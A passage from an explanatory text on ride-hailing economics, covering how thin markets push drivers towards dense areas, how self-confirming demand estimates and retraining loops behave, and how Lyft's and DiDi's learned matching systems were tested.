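where $n_i$ is the number of waiting drivers, $\lambda_i$ is the number of requests per minute, and $k$ depends on the district's size and traffic. Drivers move between districts until neither offers a shorter $W$. Suppose two districts have the same size, with $k=50$, and the quiet one always has a third of all requests. The city then loses half its requests and half its waiting drivers, twice over:

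| Requests per minute, busy and quiet | Waiting drivers in total | In the busy district | In the quiet district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 60 | 41 | 19 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The quiet district's share of demand stays the same throughout. In the thick market, the district gets nearly its fair share of drivers. After the first halving, its share of drivers falls slightly. After the second, pickups there take so long that no division of the 15 drivers keeps both districts equally attractive, and all the drivers leave the quiet one.

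Ghili and Kumar prove in general that thinning a market shifts drivers towards its denser areas. Testing this is difficult because riders who find no car leave no trip record, so Ghili and Kumar use the fact that people who travel somewhere usually travel back. If Lyft takes 100 people into a district and only 70 out, while Uber takes similar numbers both ways, some of Lyft's riders probably couldn't get a car home.

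Using New York data from July 2017 to December 2019, the study found that Uber, Lyft and a smaller company, Via, all had fewer departures per arrival in less busy areas. The gap was wider for smaller companies, and it remained after adjusting for differences in borough and land use. Records from Ride Austin, a non-profit service in Texas, showed that pickup times affect where drivers choose to work, which supports the mechanism. A revised version of the study, *Spatial Distribution of Access to Service*, reaches the same conclusions about density and platform size.

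They estimate that a platform in New York needed between 3.29 and 3.64 million rides a month to avoid neglecting the outer areas. In April 2020 the city's large app services together provided about 4.3 million trips, so at most one could have reached that size. The estimate is based on ordinary years and may not apply exactly to April 2020, but it suggests that the fall in demand pushed most of the companies well below the size needed to serve the whole city.

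Competition can make the concentration worse. *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets* (Chen and Geroliminis, 2026) models two companies that divide their fleets between two regions. The smaller company tends to keep its fleet in one region until its share of all vehicles passes a threshold. In the paper's example, two companies of similar size together serve more riders than one large and one small company.

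In a thick market, more available drivers mean lower pay for each. *Thickness and Competition in Ride-Sharing Markets* (Nikzad, 2019) shows that in a thin enough market, a larger pool of drivers raises pay instead. Each driver who returns to an empty district would make returning more worthwhile for the next, but the first to arrive faces the longest pickups and so has little reason to go.

Ghili and Kumar recommend a bonus for long pickups in outer areas, with the platform bearing part of the cost, because having more drivers there shortens pickups, which attracts still more drivers.

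### How long drivers take to respond

Any such push has to last long enough for drivers to respond to it. The best measurement of that response is in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023), which followed Uber's changes to its base fares in 36 US cities over 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed fares at different times and by different amounts in each city, so the study could separate the effect of the fare from national trends. Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber, though the research contract gave the company no right to review the paper.

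When Uber raised a fare, drivers' hourly earnings rose at once. Drivers then worked more hours while riders took fewer trips, so each driver spent more time waiting. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings were back to roughly their old level. These are the lasting effects of a 10 per cent fare rise:

| Measure | Lasting change |
|---|---|
| Share of working time with a passenger | about −7% |
| Riders' waiting time | about −6% |
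| Total hours of passenger travel | about −2.5% |
| Average surge multiplier | about −2% |
| Drivers' hourly earnings | +0.7%, not clearly different from zero |

The fare rise therefore left drivers no better paid per hour but kept more of them idle and close to riders, which moves a market away from a wild goose chase. Hall and colleagues write that ride-hailing markets have multiple equilibria, but they mean that the equilibrium differs with the fare. This does not settle the dispute about how many equilibria exist at the same fare.

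Over an eight-week adjustment, a platform that retrains weekly would fit eight successive value functions to a market that was still adjusting. Early in that period, the data would show high earnings that were about to disappear. An operator who ended a bonus after two weeks would be judging it before most of the response to it had occurred.

After a shock, the response can take longer. In an earlier version of *Labor Market Equilibration*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle attributed the quick adjustment to low barriers for new drivers and drivers' freedom to choose their hours. Lyft's freeze on new drivers removed the first condition, and fear of infection kept many existing drivers at home at any likely wage.

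Estimates from Gridwise, a service that tracks gig workers' earnings, give a rough idea of how quickly drivers returned in 2021. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Prepare to pay more for Uber and Lyft rides*, hourly earnings rose from \$18 in January to \$25 in May, while the shortfall in drivers from the pre-pandemic level shrank from 25 to 11 per cent. A pay rise of nearly 40 per cent over four months had closed just over half of the gap. NBC New York reported that drivers were about 40 per cent below capacity in early July, but that figure probably reflects a different measure, since capacity depends on the number of riders.

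Uber spent more than \$250 million on driver bonuses in the second quarter of 2021, according to Gridwise, and by the autumn it had 65 per cent more drivers than in January, Good Morning America reported. These figures do not establish whether a temporary incentive can have a lasting effect, because they do not show how many drivers came for the bonus and how many would have returned anyway. Fares, infection risk and demand were all changing over the same months, and no comparable set of cities went without the bonuses.

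## How retraining can confirm its own mistakes

A self-confirming estimate can also keep a market in a bad state. Retraining may not correct the estimate, because the new data come from a market that the old estimate shaped. Airlines had this problem before ride-hailing apps existed.

### Spiral-down in airline booking

Suppose an airline sells the seats on a flight at a high fare and a low fare. Customers who will pay the high fare tend to book late, so the airline holds some seats back for them. The number it holds back is the *protection level*, $\ell$. A standard formula, Littlewood's rule, sets it so that

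$$P(D\le \ell)=1-\frac{f_{\text{low}}}{f_{\text{high}}},$$

where $D$ is the demand for high-fare tickets and the $f$s are the two fares. If the low fare is 70 per cent of the high one, the right-hand side is 0.3. The airline should then protect a number of seats that high-fare demand exceeds on 70 per cent of flights. At that point, a 70 per cent chance of selling one more seat at the high fare is worth the same as a certain sale at the low fare.

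The rule treats high-fare demand as a fixed quantity, but some customers are flexible and buy an expensive ticket only if there isn't a cheap one. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) shows that this error can reinforce itself. When the airline opens more cheap seats, flexible customers buy fewer expensive tickets. The airline mistakes the lower sales for lower demand, protects fewer seats for high fares on the next flight, and sells even fewer expensive tickets.

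A conference paper of the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives an example with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. The airline believes that about 75 customers want only cheap tickets and that about 75 others, who book later, want only expensive ones. There are actually three groups of about 50. The first buys only cheap tickets, the second will buy either kind, and the third buys only expensive tickets. About 100 people would therefore pay the high fare if they had to.

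| | Seats protected | Revenue per flight, in high fares |
|---|---|---|
| Best level | 95 | about 96.5 |
| Airline's mistaken model, never updated | 70 | about 91 |
| Same model, updated after every flight | falls from 100 towards 0 | falls to about 71 |

The revenues are rough estimates from the example's numbers. The mistaken model alone costs the airline about 6 per cent of its revenue. Updating the model with data eventually costs the airline about a quarter of its revenue, because the protection level ends at the worst possible value.

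The updates go wrong because the airline counts only the expensive tickets it sells. Cheap seats sell first and usually sell out, so high-fare sales usually can't exceed the number of protected seats. Under Littlewood's rule, high-fare demand should exceed that number on 70 per cent of flights, but recorded sales almost never do. Nearly every update therefore lowers the number of protected seats, however many people would have paid the high fare.

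Kleywegt and colleagues say that counting the customers who arrive after the plane is full may not be enough to prevent the spiral, because the count would still leave out flexible customers who have already bought a cheap ticket. The model is deliberately simple and does not measure any real airline's losses, though they say some practitioners already knew of the effect.

### The same loop in a fleet

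In a hypothetical fleet, demand in one zone has recovered to 10 trips an hour, but the platform's estimate is still 4. The platform sends enough vehicles for 4 trips, records the 4 trips it serves, and retrains on that record, so its new estimate is again 4.

If the platform instead sends a fraction $m$ more capacity than its estimate requires, each round of retraining gives

$$\text{new estimate}=\min\{\text{true demand},\ (1+m)\times\text{old estimate}\}.$$

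| Round of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with no spare capacity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Estimate with 25% spare capacity | 4 | 5 | 6.25 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 10 |

With weekly retraining, the estimate takes five weeks to recover if spare capacity is 25 per cent, and would take ten if it were 10 per cent. The spare vehicles allow the estimate to correct itself slowly instead of confirming its own error. They can't help a zone whose estimate has fallen to zero, because spare capacity is a percentage of the estimate and so is also zero. Such a zone needs a fixed minimum, such as one vehicle.

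Random variation in demand, which the example leaves out, makes the problem worse. Suppose true demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 requests an hour. A fleet that can serve at most 4 an hour will serve only 3.2 on average, because it loses the extra requests in busy hours and receives fewer than 4 in quiet ones. Retraining on served trips would then lower a correct estimate of demand.

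The missing requests are *censored demand*, which goes unrecorded because no vehicle was available to meet it. Operators of shared bicycles and scooters have the same problem. Yang, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* that trip records look the same for an hour when nobody came and one when someone came but found no vehicle. Demand can also be recorded in the wrong place. In work with city planners in Providence, Rhode Island, Paul, Flynn and Overney (2023) note in *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* that when people walk to a scooter, the records show where they found it but not where they started.

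One correction is to treat the trip count as a lower limit on demand whenever vehicles ran out, so four trips from four vehicles means demand for at least four. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (Gammelli and Rodrigues, 2020) builds a forecaster on this principle. But Yang and colleagues warn that such methods may do worse when supply stays short for so long that most of the data are censored, as they would be in a zone that a platform had undersupplied for months.

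One proposed method estimates demand from, roughly, how long a vehicle stands before someone takes it. If vehicles go quickly, demand is probably high, even if few trips take place. The method outperformed existing ones on simulated data, where the true demand was known. It still needs some vehicles to arrive in the zone.

A fixed fleet limits what an operator can learn about demand. A shop can overstock for a few weeks to find out how much customers want, but a fleet operator can't overstock every district at once. *Spatial Supply Repositioning with Censored Demand Data* (Jiang, Sun and Shen, 2025) proves that different patterns of demand can produce identical records. Suppose an operator has 100 vehicles and serves two districts, each of which wants 60 vehicles on half of all days and 100 on the rest. However the operator divides the fleet, at least one district has 50 vehicles or fewer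 and runs out every day, so the operator can never tell from the records whether the two districts are busy on the same days.

The operator can still make good decisions without knowing this. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm treats running out as a reason to add vehicles, whereas the airline's updates reduced the number of protected seats when those seats sold out. After each period, the algorithm raises the targets for districts that ran out, with larger increases where another vehicle would save more, and takes the vehicles from elsewhere. Its total extra cost over the best fixed set of targets grows only with the square root of time, so the average extra cost per period shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is weaker protection against a shock than it sounds, because there may be no fixed set of targets that suits the market both before and after. The algorithm also makes smaller adjustments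 over time, so a system that had been running for years would respond slowly.

### What unserved requests leave out

Unlike a bicycle stand, a ride-hailing app can log requests that no driver serves. If all 10 riders in the example zone kept sending requests, the platform could correct its estimate in one round. Logged requests are therefore a safeguard, especially early in a shortage, before people change their habits.

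Later, the log becomes less complete. Some people see a long wait in the quote and never send a request, and others stop opening the app after a few failures. Suppose that 4 of the 6 riders the platform fails to serve each hour give up. The log then shows 6 requests an hour, of which 4 are served. The platform raises its capacity to 6 and serves every request. Its records now show supply matching demand in the zone because they omit the 4 riders an hour who gave up.

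Counting app openings as well as requests would include people who were put off by the quote, but not people who had deleted the app. The count can also be too high, because one person who tries three times may appear as three requests. Jiang and colleagues, who study shared cars, say that inferring lost demand from app data is often impractical because of privacy obstacles and sampling biases. They also cite evidence that customers who can't find a vehicle lose trust in the service, so the number of people left out of the count would grow for as long as the shortage lasts.

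### Where repeated retraining ends up

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. It calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. In its account of retraining, an operator repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and fits the best model to those data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data that result from deploying it returns the same model.

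A simple case, adapted from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, needs only one number. Suppose the current estimate is $x$ and the outcome is

$$y=s+bx,$$

where $s$ is the part of the outcome that the platform doesn't influence and $b$ is the strength of the estimate's influence. Retraining makes $y$ the next estimate. If $b$ isn't 1, the only stable estimate is $s/(1-b)$. In each row below, the estimate starts at 4, and in every row but the third the stable estimate is 10.

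| $s$ | $b$ | Next estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 7.6, 9.0, 9.6 | settles at 10 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.6, 5.1, 5.6 | settles at 10, but is only at 7.9 after ten rounds |
| 0 | 1 | 4, 4, 4 | never moves, because every estimate is stable |
| 16 | −0.6 | 13.6, 7.8, 11.3 | swings, then settles at 10 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 16.6, 2.7, 18.0 | swings grow |

The third row shows the neglected zone with no spare capacity. A negative $b$ could arise if a forecast of high earnings drew drivers to a district and so lowered each driver's earnings there.

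In this simple case, retraining converges whenever $b$ is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version, in which the condition is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L}{c}<1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss function measures the model's error; $L$ limits how quickly its slope changes, and $c$ is its minimum curvature. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon L/c$. If this factor is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A platform's forecasts could alternate in a similar way if announcing a shortage drew every nearby driver and announcing a surplus sent them all away.

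Convergence can also be too slow to notice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so people stop once the updates are small enough. With $s=0.1$ and $b=0.99$, an estimate of 4 rises by only 0.06 in the next round. An engineer might well conclude that the estimate had settled, although it is still almost 6 below its stable value.

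Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining can be enough to calculate where the process will end. In the second row of the table, the estimate moves from 4 to 4.6 and then to 5.14. The second change is 0.9 times the first, so $b$ is 0.9. Then $s$ is 4.6 − 0.9 × 4 = 1, and the stable estimate is 10. The calculation works only if the estimate moves, so it can't be used for a zone stuck at 4. Hardt points out that it also becomes unreliable if $s$ or $b$ changes between rounds. Both may change after a shock.

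*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. After a shock, though, some of that earlier data describes the old market.

A stable model need not be the best one. Retraining finds the model that best fits the data produced under the current model, but does not account for how the data would change under a different model. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one such case, when the forecast chance of heads is $0.5+\theta$, the true chance is $0.7+0.2\theta$. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, which matches the true chance. A forecast of 83 per cent is too high, since the true chance is then about 77 per cent, but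 it has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable. The stable and best models are close together when the model has only a weak influence on the data.

Predictive accuracy may be the wrong goal for a fleet. In the neglected zone, an estimate of 4 perfectly predicts the number of served trips, but some riders go unserved. An estimate of 10 would be just as accurate if the platform acted on it, and the platform would then serve everyone.

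### Policies that change their own market

Dispatch policies affect more than one quantity. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to decision processes in which deploying a policy changes both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. A performatively stable policy is one that is optimal in the market that results from deploying it. The paper proves that retraining converges to such a policy if the market's response meets certain conditions and the objective includes a *regulariser*, an added term that smooths the solution.

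In that model, the market responds to a new policy at once. Real drivers take longer, about eight weeks in the study of Uber's fare changes by Hall and colleagues. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, therefore let the market depend on its own previous state as well as on the policy. They compare three schedules:

- retraining after every round;
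- waiting several rounds, then retraining on data from the last one only;
- waiting several rounds, then retraining on data from all of them, with more from the recent ones.

The retraining schedules were tested in a small grid world where one simulated agent proposes moves and another, which adapts gradually, overrides some of them. The third schedule converged fastest, although it retrained only once every three rounds. In its main version, about 30, 33 and 37 per cent of the data came from the first, second and third rounds. The result suggests that weekly retraining can be too frequent for a market that takes two months to respond, but a grid world with two agents is much simpler than a city.

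Retraining can converge to a stable policy that earns less than the best one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first method proved to reach the best policy in a practical number of steps. The method tries pairs of slightly different policies and measures the difference in total reward after the environment responds. The proof requires a sufficiently strong regulariser and a smooth response from the environment. It also assumes that every policy visits every state often enough, which isn't true of a fleet that avoids a district. On a real platform, each trial would have to last long enough for drivers and riders to respond, so running many trials could take years.

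*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that convergence can guarantee very little about places the fleet doesn't visit. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) had proved that, for predictions alone, a broad class of continuously updated algorithms reaches stability however the data respond. Mandal finds that this holds for policies only in a weaker, *local* sense. The local measure weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it, while the *global* measure uses how often an alternative policy would visit it.

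Mandal constructs a case in which the score on the local measure is perfect, but no mixture of policies comes close to global stability. The local measure gives zero weight to a recovering suburb that the fleet never enters, so a policy could ignore the suburb and still count as locally stable. An operator who checked only whether retraining had stopped changing the policy would miss the suburb's recovery.

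### Prices that teach nothing

Pricing can go wrong in the same way. A *myopic* pricing policy sets the price that looks best under its current estimates, without considering how much it will learn from the result. Its estimates may then settle on wrong values, which economists call *incomplete learning*. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) explains this problem for an electricity company that pays customers to cut their use.

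Suppose a platform charges \$20 for a ride and receives 10 requests an hour. It estimates hourly requests as $20-0.5p$, where $p$ is the price in dollars. Under this formula, a price of \$20 maximizes fare revenue, at \$200 an hour. After a shock, riders become more sensitive to price and hourly requests follow $30-p$. The best price is now \$15, which would bring in \$225 an hour. But at \$20 both formulas predict 10 requests, so the platform sees nothing unusual and keeps its price.

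*Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019) uses the term "uninformative price" for a price at which all the candidate demand curves meet. The only way to tell the curves apart is to charge a different price for a while. At \$18 the two formulas predict 11 and 12 requests an hour, and at \$16 they predict 12 and 14. If requests vary randomly, telling the formulas apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly 46 hours at \$18 or 13 hours at \$16. If the old formula was right, the test loses \$2 an hour at \$18 and \$8 an hour at \$16. The total loss is about \$100 either way, because the test at \$16 loses more per hour but ends sooner.

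Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because in the worst case any pricing policy falls behind a seller who knows the true demand by an amount that grows at least as fast as the square root of time. A myopic policy can lose much more. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) reports that, in simulations of another electricity programme, myopic prices quickly settled at a wrong value, so the losses grew in proportion to time. Adding small random changes to the same policy's prices brought its estimates to the true values.

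### What exploration costs, and who pays

The common remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse in order to learn from it. Examples are placing spare vehicles in a quiet zone and charging test prices.

How much a platform needs to experiment depends on what its ordinary decisions already reveal. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) studies an online retailer that bids for advertising. If the retailer bids zero, it gets no clicks and learns nothing about them, but a single positive bid is informative. To learn how customers respond to prices, however, it must repeatedly charge something other than the price that looks best. By analogy, a platform may learn something about an abandoned zone by sending a few vehicles there, but it learns little about riders' sensitivity to price from one unusual fare.

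Deliberate exploration is sometimes unnecessary. *Learning to bid and bundle* cites work by den Boer and Zwart on sellers with limited stock. The best price for these sellers changes as their stock runs down, so they observe demand at many prices without experimenting. Surge pricing also produces many fares, but those fares rise when more people want rides, so a platform that simply compared requests at high and low fares would underestimate how many riders a high fare puts off.

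Jiang and colleagues analyse an exploration plan that gives each location in turn enough vehicles to reveal its true demand, which leaves too few for riders elsewhere. Its guarantee holds only if demand in different places is independent. The upper limit on the plan's total extra cost grows with the two-thirds power of time, compared with the square root of time for their main algorithm. Over 1,000 periods, ignoring constants, that is 100 versus about 32.

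Testing a zone also costs human drivers money, unless the platform pays them for it. A driver who spends an hour in an empty zone loses most of an hour's earnings, and the result may still be inconclusive. If the zone averages one request an hour, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in one hour and a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in three.

Such a short test can't detect riders who have stopped opening the app, because they don't know that a car is there. To win them back, the platform would have to keep the service reliable until people noticed, and its spare vehicles would look like waste until then. Requiring a minimum spread of vehicles, as Jusup and colleagues did in their Shenzhen simulation, would provide some of this coverage continuously, although they didn't test it with retraining.

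Exploration disrupts service less while riders are scarce, as they were in New York in late 2020, because vehicles sent to test quiet districts would often have been idle anyway. During the driver shortage of 2021, each test vehicle would probably have left someone else waiting. A platform that put off exploring until the shortage would probably have delayed more riders to gather the same information, and would have entered the recovery still using estimates from the slump.

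## Updating the policy while it runs

A company that retrains its policy once a week can spend days using estimates that its own data already contradict. Lyft's matching system, launched in late 2021, instead updates its estimates every few seconds from the trips and idle time of drivers working at that moment.

### Why Lyft wanted continuous updates

When COVID-19 arrived, Lyft first tried to adjust its existing matching algorithm. Sébastien Martin, then a postdoctoral fellow at the company, recalls in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023) that this was much harder than expected. That difficulty, together with the uneven recovery and long driver shortages described earlier, persuaded Azagirre and colleagues, including Martin, to build a system that could adapt by itself.

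Weekly offline training adapts slowly. If each round uses the last four weeks of data, the first model trained after a shock gets at most a quarter of its data from the new market. The old data takes four weeks to drop out, and by then the market in a recovering city may have changed again.

### One cycle of the algorithm

Each cycle starts with the value of every available driver's position. Lyft could store a separate value for each combination of place, time and vehicle type, but many combinations would have almost no trips behind them. It therefore builds each value from shared parts, called *factors*:

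$$V(s)\approx\sum_{k\in K(s)} w_s(k)\,v(k).$$

Here $K(s)$ is the set of factors that apply to a driver in state $s$. A factor can be a square on the map, a band of time, a type of vehicle or a combination of these. The system learns the factor values $v(k)$, while the weights $w_s(k)$ are fixed in advance. For map squares, the weight is inversely proportional to the driver's distance from the centre of the square. Neural networks can also estimate driver values, but Azagirre and colleagues considered them too opaque for such a critical part of the business.

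The system then uses the current values to calculate the advantage of each possible match, as defined earlier, and passes it to the solver as the match's weight. It repeats this every few seconds, so each batch uses the latest values.

Finally, the system uses the results of the batch to update the values. It applies the rule introduced at the start for learning from a single trip, called a *temporal-difference update*. The rule moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a *target*, which is the trip's payment plus the discounted value of its destination. Suppose a driver's position is worth \$145, and the driver gets a \$12 trip to a place worth \$150. Ignoring discounting, the target is \$162, so with $\alpha=0.01$ the value of the starting point rises by 17 cents. The system can make this update before the trip ends because it already knows the fare and the destination.

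For an idle driver, the update treats the next four seconds as a trip that pays nothing. The discount makes the target slightly lower than the current value, so idle drivers gradually lower the value of the place where they are waiting. The rule learns only from matched and idle drivers, so a request that no driver takes does not directly raise a district's value, even if the district has no drivers.

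### How quickly the estimates change

If the target stays fixed and $\alpha$ is 0.01, each update removes 1 per cent of the remaining error. After $n$ updates, $0.99^n$ of the original error is left, so the error halves after 69 updates. That takes about 21 minutes in a zone with 200 updates an hour, but about 35 days in a zone with two a day.

A larger step size speeds this up but makes the estimate noisier, because each trip's fare and destination are partly random. If individual targets vary independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the estimate's standard deviation eventually approaches $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. The table assumes $\sigma$ is \$40.

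| Step size $\alpha$ | Updates to halve the error | Time at 200 updates an hour | Time at two updates a day | Noise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 21 minutes | 35 days | \$2.80 |
| 0.025 | 28 | 8 minutes | 14 days | \$4.50 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 minutes | 3.5 days | \$9.20 |

With a step size of 0.1, the noise in the difference between two zones would be about \$13. That is more than the \$10 gap between the two districts in the earlier example of an outdated table, so the solver would often rank them wrongly. A small step is enough for the busy zone, but the quiet zone needs a large one to keep up. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues handle this at DiDi with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the step for each zone according to how often and how much its value has been changing.

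They also reduce noise by replacing each fare in the update with a running average of fares from the same zone, so that a short-lived promotion doesn't distort the value. This smoothing also delays the response to a lasting change in fares. In simulation, their system completed fewer trips early in the day than a previous version without the smoothing, though it did better at peak times. They suspect that smoothing and other changes meant to make the system more robust slowed its learning.

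The figure of 69 updates assumes a fixed target, but the target includes the estimated value of the destination, which may also be outdated. In the \$145 example, suppose a shock has cut the true value of the starting point to \$70 and of the destination to \$60. If the destination's estimated value is still \$150, the update raises the starting point's estimated value when it should lower it. The correction has to begin at the destination, where drivers sit idle or get poor trips, and then spread back through later trips that end there.

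This makes a citywide error much slower to correct. Suppose every zone is overvalued by the same amount, and discounting takes 10 per cent off the destination's value on each trip. The target then contains 90 per cent of the error, so an update with $\alpha=0.01$ removes only 0.1 per cent of it. Halving the error takes 693 updates in each zone, which is about three and a half hours at 200 an hour and almost a year at two a day. Errors in the differences between zones can still shrink quickly. If two zones send trips to the same mix of destinations and receive updates equally often, the error in the difference between their values halves in 69 updates. Matching depends mostly on such differences, so a platform can recover much of its performance before its values are right.

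Azagirre and colleagues illustrate how quickly Lyft's system responds with the example of New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce. Driver values began that week near the previous week's level, rose above it on New Year's Eve, stayed higher for several days, and returned to it in the last two days. The values moved in the right direction without anyone retraining the model, but Lyft doesn't report how riders or drivers fared that week, or how an offline policy would have done. A holiday surge is also easier to learn from than a collapse in demand, because the system gets more updates when there are more trips.

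### What zones can learn from each other

Without shared factors, the policy might never learn the values for a quiet zone. If the zone had two trips a day and a separate value for each of the 168 hours in a week, each value would receive one update about every 12 weeks, and halving an error would take 16 years.

Suppose instead that the value of a position in the quiet zone is 70 per cent of its own factor plus 30 per cent of the factor for a busy zone next door. If the busy zone's factor falls by \$50 in an afternoon, the quiet zone's value falls by \$15 even if no trips start there. If a storm has emptied both zones, this update is useful, because the quiet zone's own trips would have taken weeks to provide the same information. But if offices have closed in the busy zone while people in the quiet one travel as before, the \$15 fall is a mistake, and the quiet zone has only two trips a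 day to correct it.

Sharing by distance does the most harm along boundaries like this one, such as those between Manhattan's commercial and residential zones in 2020. Factors for smaller areas keep the boundary sharper, but each is estimated from fewer trips.

Tang and colleagues show the effect in a simulation of DiDi's V1D3 system, which also shares values between nearby areas. They added 300 orders in one map cell over four minutes. The cell's value rose until the extra orders stopped, then returned to normal as drivers served them. Values in the surrounding cells also rose, but by less the further away they were. When they added drivers instead of orders, values fell in the same pattern. Spreading higher values to nearby cells is helpful for a concert because it attracts drivers who are close enough to arrive in time.

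Sharing can also correct some self-confirming estimates. A district that drivers avoid produces no updates of its own, but its value can rise with that of a recovering neighbour until the solver starts sending drivers there again. Sharing doesn't help a district whose neighbours are also empty, or one that recovers before its neighbours do.

### The switchback experiment of 2021

In an ordinary A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random half of its users and compares the two halves. This would not have worked at Lyft, because riders in both halves share the same drivers. If the new algorithm left drivers in better places, riders in the old half would benefit too, and the comparison would miss part of the effect. The two halves would also compete for the same cars, so a gain in one could cause a loss in the other. The usual remedy is the on-off comparison described earlier, known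 as a *switchback* test. As *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains, this test reduces the problem by treating the whole city as one unit.

Switching creates its own problem, called *carryover*. When Lyft turned the new algorithm off, the old one started with an advantage because drivers were still where the new one had put them. By the time Lyft turned the new algorithm back on, the drivers were badly placed again. Most measures took two to three hours to stabilise, so Lyft discarded data from just before and after each switch. It also concluded that it needed periods of more than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour periods but only 42 four-hour ones, so longer periods mean a longer test, and the final experiment lasted a month.

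*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that leaving out data from the period after each switch improves a switchback test's estimates considerably. In the paper's model of carryover, the error of a standard test, which keeps that data, shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the test's length, so halving the error requires a test at least eight times as long.

Compared with Lyft's earlier matching system, the new algorithm had these effects:

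- 13 per cent fewer requests for which Lyft could find no driver;
- 3 per cent fewer cancellations by riders;
- 1 per cent more five-star ratings;
- more than \$30 million a year in extra revenue, by Lyft's internal estimate.

The percentages are relative changes, so if 5 per cent of requests had gone without a driver before, the new figure would be 4.35 per cent. Lyft achieved the improvement without paying extra driver bonuses. Martin told Kellogg Insight that the gain came from making better use of drivers' time, not from more people using the app.

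The experiment is strong evidence that the new system beat the old one, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of continuous updates. The old system ignored what a driver would earn after the trip, so the 13 per cent improvement combines the effect of using driver values at all with the effect of updating them live. A policy trained offline every week might have achieved part of it. Testing that policy alongside the other two systems would have separated the effects.

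The test also took place in 2021, during the recovery, so it provides little evidence about a collapse in demand, when drivers far outnumber riders. As explained earlier, a test like this would be hard to run in a collapse. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists rapidly changing systems and large carryover effects among the cases where such tests may be unsuitable.

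The comparison also leaves out slow responses. A driver who decides to work more because the new matches pay better will be on the road during the old algorithm's hours too, so the extra supply won't show up as a difference between the two algorithms. Hall and colleagues' work on Uber suggests that such responses take about eight weeks, twice the length of Lyft's experiment.

### Weaker results in small cities

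DiDi tested the system from *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* in five cities over two weeks, switching every three hours between it and a standard method that didn't look ahead. The average gain of just over 1.3 per cent in driver income conceals large differences:

| | Change in driver income | Change in completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| City I (large) | +2.0% | +0.3% |
| City II (large) | +1.3% | +0.7% |
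| City IV (medium) | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| City V (small) | −0.7% | −0.8% |
| City VI (small) | +0.1% | −1.1% |

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that the simpler method already works well where riders and drivers are sparse. Another possible reason is that small cities supply too few updates for the values to become accurate. If so, a large city that lost most of its trips could have the same problem. Lyft, however, reports improvements in both its dense and its sparse regions. Its shared factors may have helped, but the two companies also operate in different markets and replaced different methods.

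DiDi's three-hour periods were barely longer than the time Lyft's market took to settle, so the trial may have understated the benefit. After launching the system fully in one city, DiDi compared that city with 36 others and estimated an improvement of about 5.3 per cent in an undisclosed mix of measures. This method captures slower effects, but is more easily distorted by other changes in the city at the same time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts the reliably measured gains at about 1 per cent.

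### Combining stored data with live updates

In the three-city simulations mentioned earlier, Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues also made the comparison that Lyft's experiment lacks, between values trained offline and values updated continuously. These are the gains in driver income over matching by pickup distance, averaged over three days:

| | Trained offline | Updated online |
|---|---|---|
| City I | 2.9% | 4.3% |
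| City II | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| City III | 3.1% | 4.2% |

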